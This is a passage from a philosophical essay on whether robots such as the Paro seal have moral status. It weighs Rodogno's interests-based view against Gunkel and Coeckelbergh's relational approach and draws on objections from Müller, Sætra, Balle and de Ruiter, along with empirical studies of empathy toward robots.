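Coeckelbergh and Gunkel object that philosophers can't agree on which property gives a being moral status, and couldn't check whether a robot has it even if they did. Rodogno's chapter suggests an answer to the first objection, though he doesn't present it as a reply to them. He holds that the property is having interests, and his reason is that human beings can't have moral norms for a thing's own sake unless they can make sense of things going well or badly for it.

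The second half is harder to avoid, because his conclusion also depends on the factual claim that present-day robots have no such interests. In *Why Care About Robots?*, Coeckelbergh (2018) says we can never be certain about other beings and suggests that we err on the side of caution, "just in case the suffering is real".

Müller (2021) answers this kind of argument in *Is it time for robot rights?* He says we can't be certain that trees don't feel either, and it doesn't follow that we should treat them as if they did. He would use the best scientific theory to interpret behavior and inner structure, as researchers do when they study whether fish feel pain. Rodogno could say the same about Paro, though this is an inference. Engineers know what its parts do, and nothing in that knowledge suggests that a kick could be bad for it. If the mere possibility of suffering were enough to require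 care, we would have to be as careful with the woman's wheelchair.

Coeckelbergh partly agrees. In a 2020 paper on indirect moral standing, he stays neutral about whether robots have standing of their own, but adds that he doesn't see how they could and that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks they do. So doubt does little to weaken Rodogno's verdict on Paro. It would matter more if a robot complained of pain and its makers couldn't explain why. Rodogno's condition specifies what such a robot would need to have, but he gives no way to detect it.

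Rodogno's condition is also relational in one respect. Whether an interest is humanly recognizable depends both on the being that has it and on what human beings can understand, just as whether a mushroom is edible depends both on the mushroom and on who is eating it. Intelligent aliens who used their own understanding as the standard might arrive at a different list of moral patients. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could fairly say that this is no longer a pure properties approach, though neither seems to have done so.

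Rodogno's condition isn't relational in Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's sense. A robot with recognizable interests would be a moral patient before anyone had met it or grown fond of it, just as a mushroom is edible even if nobody ever finds it. People who had lived with Paro for years could still be wrong about its moral status.

### "Is" and "ought"

Gunkel accuses those who base moral status on properties of deriving what ought to be from what is. But facts can limit duties without creating any. For example, nobody has a duty to be in two places at once, because nobody can be. So Rodogno doesn't necessarily make this mistake when he starts from human biology and psychology and ends with claims about moral norms.

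Even that small step relies on the principle that no one is obliged to do the impossible. Rodogno needs a principle too, perhaps that a norm has to make sense to the beings it binds. His neo-sentimentalism may help him here, because calling guilt "fitting" already evaluates it, so he isn't deriving values from psychology alone. This defense is inferred, and Gunkel could reject the principle, but he and Rodogno would then be arguing about a premise rather than a missing step.

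A more awkward question is how to tell a limit of human psychology from a habit. Rodogno can answer this for slavery, since slave owners were able to understand the interests they ignored. But if a machine had a very strange inner life, we might not know whether our failure to understand it was permanent.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say in their chapter that they reverse the usual direction by deriving the "is", a being's properties, from a prior "ought". Müller points out that the problems with Gunkel's four combinations of "can" and "should" are no reason to give up the distinction between facts and norms.

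It is also unclear where the prior "ought" comes from. Suppose the staff already treat Paro gently. To conclude from this fact about the staff that a new care worker owes Paro gentleness is to derive an "ought" from an "is" after all. Gunkel could reply, following Levinas, that the seal makes a demand on whoever meets it, so there is an "ought" from the start. But then he has to explain why Paro makes this demand and a vacuum cleaner doesn't.

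Coeckelbergh acknowledges the difficulty in the 2020 paper, writing that a user's care for a teddy bear or a robot doesn't seem to justify its moral standing, and that a gap still seems to exist between the descriptive and the normative. He tries to bridge it with indirect arguments, which assume that human beings matter. These arguments work, but the duties they establish are owed to people. Gunkel's charge therefore seems to count more against the relational approach than against Rodogno's view.

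### What attachment shows

Rodogno compares fondness for Paro with tears for a character in a novel, which are real but create no duties to the character. Coeckelbergh starts from similar reactions. When the company Boston Dynamics kicked its robot dog Spot to show how well it kept its balance, people wrote "Poor Spot!", and one said that kicking even a robot dog "just seems wrong". He also discusses *La Cour des Miracles*, an installation by Bill Vorn and Louis-Philippe Demers in which metal machines groan and seem to be in pain. He says we may feel for them even though we know they are machines.

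This example suits Rodogno well because it is literally a work of art. Coeckelbergh, however, responds to the objection that the suffering is fake by asking how sure we are that the suffering of humans and animals is real. The comparison is weak because we can fully explain the groaning without mentioning pain, since the artists built the machines to groan, and we have no such explanation of a dog's yelp. Coeckelbergh is more convincing when he says that people have no shared language for machines they feel for, because the available words sort everything into humans and things. Rodogno could accept that, since it is a point about people.

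Balle shares Coeckelbergh's concern that philosophers leave empathy for robots unexplained, but defends this empathy differently. On Balle's reading of Løgstrup, people are naturally self-absorbed, and spontaneous responses such as trust, mercy and empathy free them from this for a while. Balle tells of a friend who met two lost tourists looking for a meal after everything had closed and invited them home without stopping to think. She remembers the evening as one of her best. Balle argues that the friend might still have escaped her self-absorption if the tourists had been actors who needed no help, and that a robot could in principle free someone in the same way.

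Balle concludes that people may treat a particular robot as a moral patient, not that everyone must. Balle adds that this status comes from the robot's relation to human beings, so Rodogno could accept most of the argument, though he hasn't commented on it. Oddly, Balle keeps only the benefit to the helper, whereas Løgstrup valued these responses because they help the other person. Balle admits that this probably goes beyond what Løgstrup intended. The argument also gives no reason for restraint to a visitor who feels nothing for the seal.

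There is some evidence that empathy for robots goes deeper than politeness. Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, showed 15 students 56 photographs of human and robot hands. In half of them something painful was happening, such as a knife cutting a finger, and in the other half the object was a short distance from the hand. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's response to each picture. The main results were:

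- **From 500 to 650 milliseconds after the picture appeared**, painful pictures produced a larger response than harmless ones, for human and robot hands alike.
- **From 350 to 500 milliseconds**, the painful pictures made a significant difference only for human hands. But the direct test of whether the two kinds of hand differed in this respect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079), so the contrast is uncertain.
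- **In ratings made afterward**, the students saw more pain in the painful pictures of both kinds, but the gap was larger for human hands.

The sample was small (15 people, 12 of them men), and the robot hand had the same basic shape as a human one. Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) note in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain* that research of this kind has mostly used a limited range of images.

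In *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021) tested whether contact with an AI system's work changes the moral standing people see in the system. They first had 45 people guess who had made a set of AI-generated images, and kept the ten that divided opinion most. Another 140 people then priced these images at up to $10,000 each and rated the mind of the system that made them. Some saw and priced the images first, while others rated the system first. Seeing the images first made no significant difference to how much general agency or experience people credited to the system. On a scale from 0 to 4, they gave it an average of 0.34 for experience. But those who rated its mind first priced the images at about $2,100 on average, while the others priced them at about $3,200.

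In a second study with 263 people, the researchers also showed participants what others had supposedly thought the images were worth and made some of these figures three times too high or too low. This had no significant effect on the system's perceived moral status, which averaged 1.17 out of 4.

These results are in some tension with the claim that people respond to a robot first and attribute properties to it afterward, because thinking about the system's mind seems to have changed how people responded to its work. But pricing pictures is very different from living with a robot, and Lima and colleagues say their setup may not have captured the interactions Gunkel and Coeckelbergh had in mind. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh cite the study as a sign that empirical work on the subject is succeeding, but don't discuss its findings.

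Better data still couldn't settle moral status. Even if everyone who lives with Paro came to believe that they owe it kindness, we could ask whether they are right. The students' brains responded to photographs, which cannot feel pain, so such a response doesn't show that the thing people are responding to is in pain.

People's indifference to a machine proves just as little about its moral status. In *Should Robots Have Standing?*, Gerdes, Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2022) describe a survey by Martínez and Winter in which only about a third of American adults favored personhood and standing for AI that was assumed to be sentient. The question was about legal status, but if ascription also settled moral status, a machine that really suffered would have no claim on us as long as most people were unmoved. When Coeckelbergh says in 2018 that a robot's standing depends on how people talk about it,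 he is careful to add that this is a descriptive point.

### Who is left out

Both sides want to avoid repeating old exclusions. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, argues that the relational approach remains human-centered because it makes a robot's standing depend entirely on how humans perceive and treat it. In his account, the approach avoids the view that only or mainly humans matter, but not the view that things matter because of what humans value. Sætra notes that Gunkel made nearly the same complaint about Darling.

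Gunkel and Coeckelbergh don't answer this charge directly, but they say that their approach avoids anthropocentric bias and that humans "need not be the moral reference point". They also say that we only have access to how things appear relative to us, which seems to put the human point of view back at the center. Sætra's objection therefore stands, though he doesn't think that being human-centered is always bad. Rodogno is also human-centered, and openly so, since he limits morality to interests that humans can understand. His view permanently excludes any beings whose interests we can't understand.

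Sætra also uses Paro to raise a dilemma. If I grow close to one Paro, do I have duties only to that one, or to every Paro? If only actual relationships count, I have no duties to an identical seal still in its box. If a *possible* relationship is enough, then what matters is a property that all Paros share. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply to the general complaint that their approach still relies on properties. They say they never wanted to get rid of properties, only to stop treating them as the starting point, and they call the properties approach itself a camouflaged form of relationalism.

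The reply is clever, but it doesn't answer a point they quote from Sven Nyholm. Nyholm grants that Gunkel is probably right about the order in which people usually think, but denies that this makes mental properties unimportant to how we should treat others. Similarly, a doctor may guess the diagnosis before looking for the symptoms, but whether the guess is right still depends on the symptoms.

Müller worries that the relational approach gives moral status to too many things. He likes nice pencils and feels some responsibility toward them. If feeling responsible for a thing were enough to give it moral status, his pencils would have it. If a whole society worshipped pencils, he says, outsiders should respect the worshippers' pencils but needn't conclude that pencils have moral status. He also objects that if our responses create moral status, nobody can respond wrongly and there is no moral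 progress.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that relativism doesn't mean anything goes. They prefer to speak of pluralism, in which cultures share norms but interpret them differently, and they quote the rhetoric scholar Robert Scott, who holds that relativism requires people to establish standards together and keep renewing them. They add that moral status is a social fact, and that a community's language limits what its members can sensibly say about it. This answers the case of one man and his pencils, but not that of the society of worshippers. It is also worrying for people a society excludes, because slavery was a social fact too, and slaves had no say in the standards.

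Coeckelbergh has a better answer in the 2020 paper. He imagines a woman who has learned from propaganda that a certain group isn't fully human. She meets a member of the group, feels that she owes this person something, and begins to doubt what she was taught. The encounter corrects a false belief about who counts, which an argument about properties might not have done. Rodogno could agree and explain that the woman has noticed interests she had been taught to overlook. The case shows that encounters can be good evidence, but if they are evidence, they can also mislead.

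De Ruiter develops this last point in *Dangerous liaisons* (2025). Some philosophers hold that human moral status also comes from how people learn to respect and value each other, and de Ruiter argues that social AI creates a problem for this view. Companies design it to evoke moral responses by imitating the traits and forms of interaction that matter between people or with animals. If we can't take such interactions at face value, we need further grounds for saying which relations confer moral status.

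A manufacturer could, for instance, sell two robot seals with the same circuits and make one of them whimper when the customer stops paying. For Rodogno, the whimper wouldn't change its moral status, because neither seal has interests. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh don't discuss de Ruiter in the chapter, but their remarks about power suggest they could reply that a community is free to reject relations that a company has engineered. The community would still need a reason to reject these relations and not others, and the obvious reason is that the robots can't be hurt. This seems to be the most serious problem for the relational approach, and it gets worse as companies get better at making machines that people love.

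### The visitor who kicks the seal

Suppose a visitor to the care home kicks Paro across the day room while the woman watches. Coeckelbergh's 2020 paper gives four conditions, each of which he considers enough to give a robot indirect moral standing:

1. Other people would think that someone who treats the robot badly is a bad person, or might go on to treat people badly.
2. A human being is attached to the robot and feels for it.
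3. The robot takes part in play or work with people that ought to continue.
4. The user seriously doubts whether the robot has moral standing.

The first three clearly apply. The staff will think badly of the visitor, the woman loves the seal, and playing with it does her good. Rodogno can accept all of these as derivative reasons. Müller agrees, and says that an object such as a teddy bear has a "derived moral status" because its owner matters. So all three can say that the visitor did wrong and should apologize to the woman.

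Rodogno could even address the fourth condition, though he doesn't discuss it. A visitor who half believes that the seal can feel, and kicks it anyway, is willing to hurt something. Rodogno can blame him for that willingness even if the kick hurt nothing. Coeckelbergh would go further and say that the doubt itself gives the seal some moral standing.

Gunkel would probably find this unsatisfying because it protects the seal for our sake, which is what he objected to in Darling. He could say that the visitor failed to respond to the seal itself. But he doesn't claim that today's robots have rights, so it is unclear whether he would say that the visitor wronged the seal.

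The verdicts can differ once the woman has died and a stranger finds the seal in a skip. Her attachment and their games are over. The stranger's character may still count, but Coeckelbergh ties this partly to how other people see him, and nobody is watching. Coeckelbergh does allow us to extend indirect standing to things with which we could imagine having a relationship. He could therefore ask the stranger to imagine having lived with the seal, and to leave it alone for that reason. Rodogno would ask what the stranger thinks could go badly for the seal.
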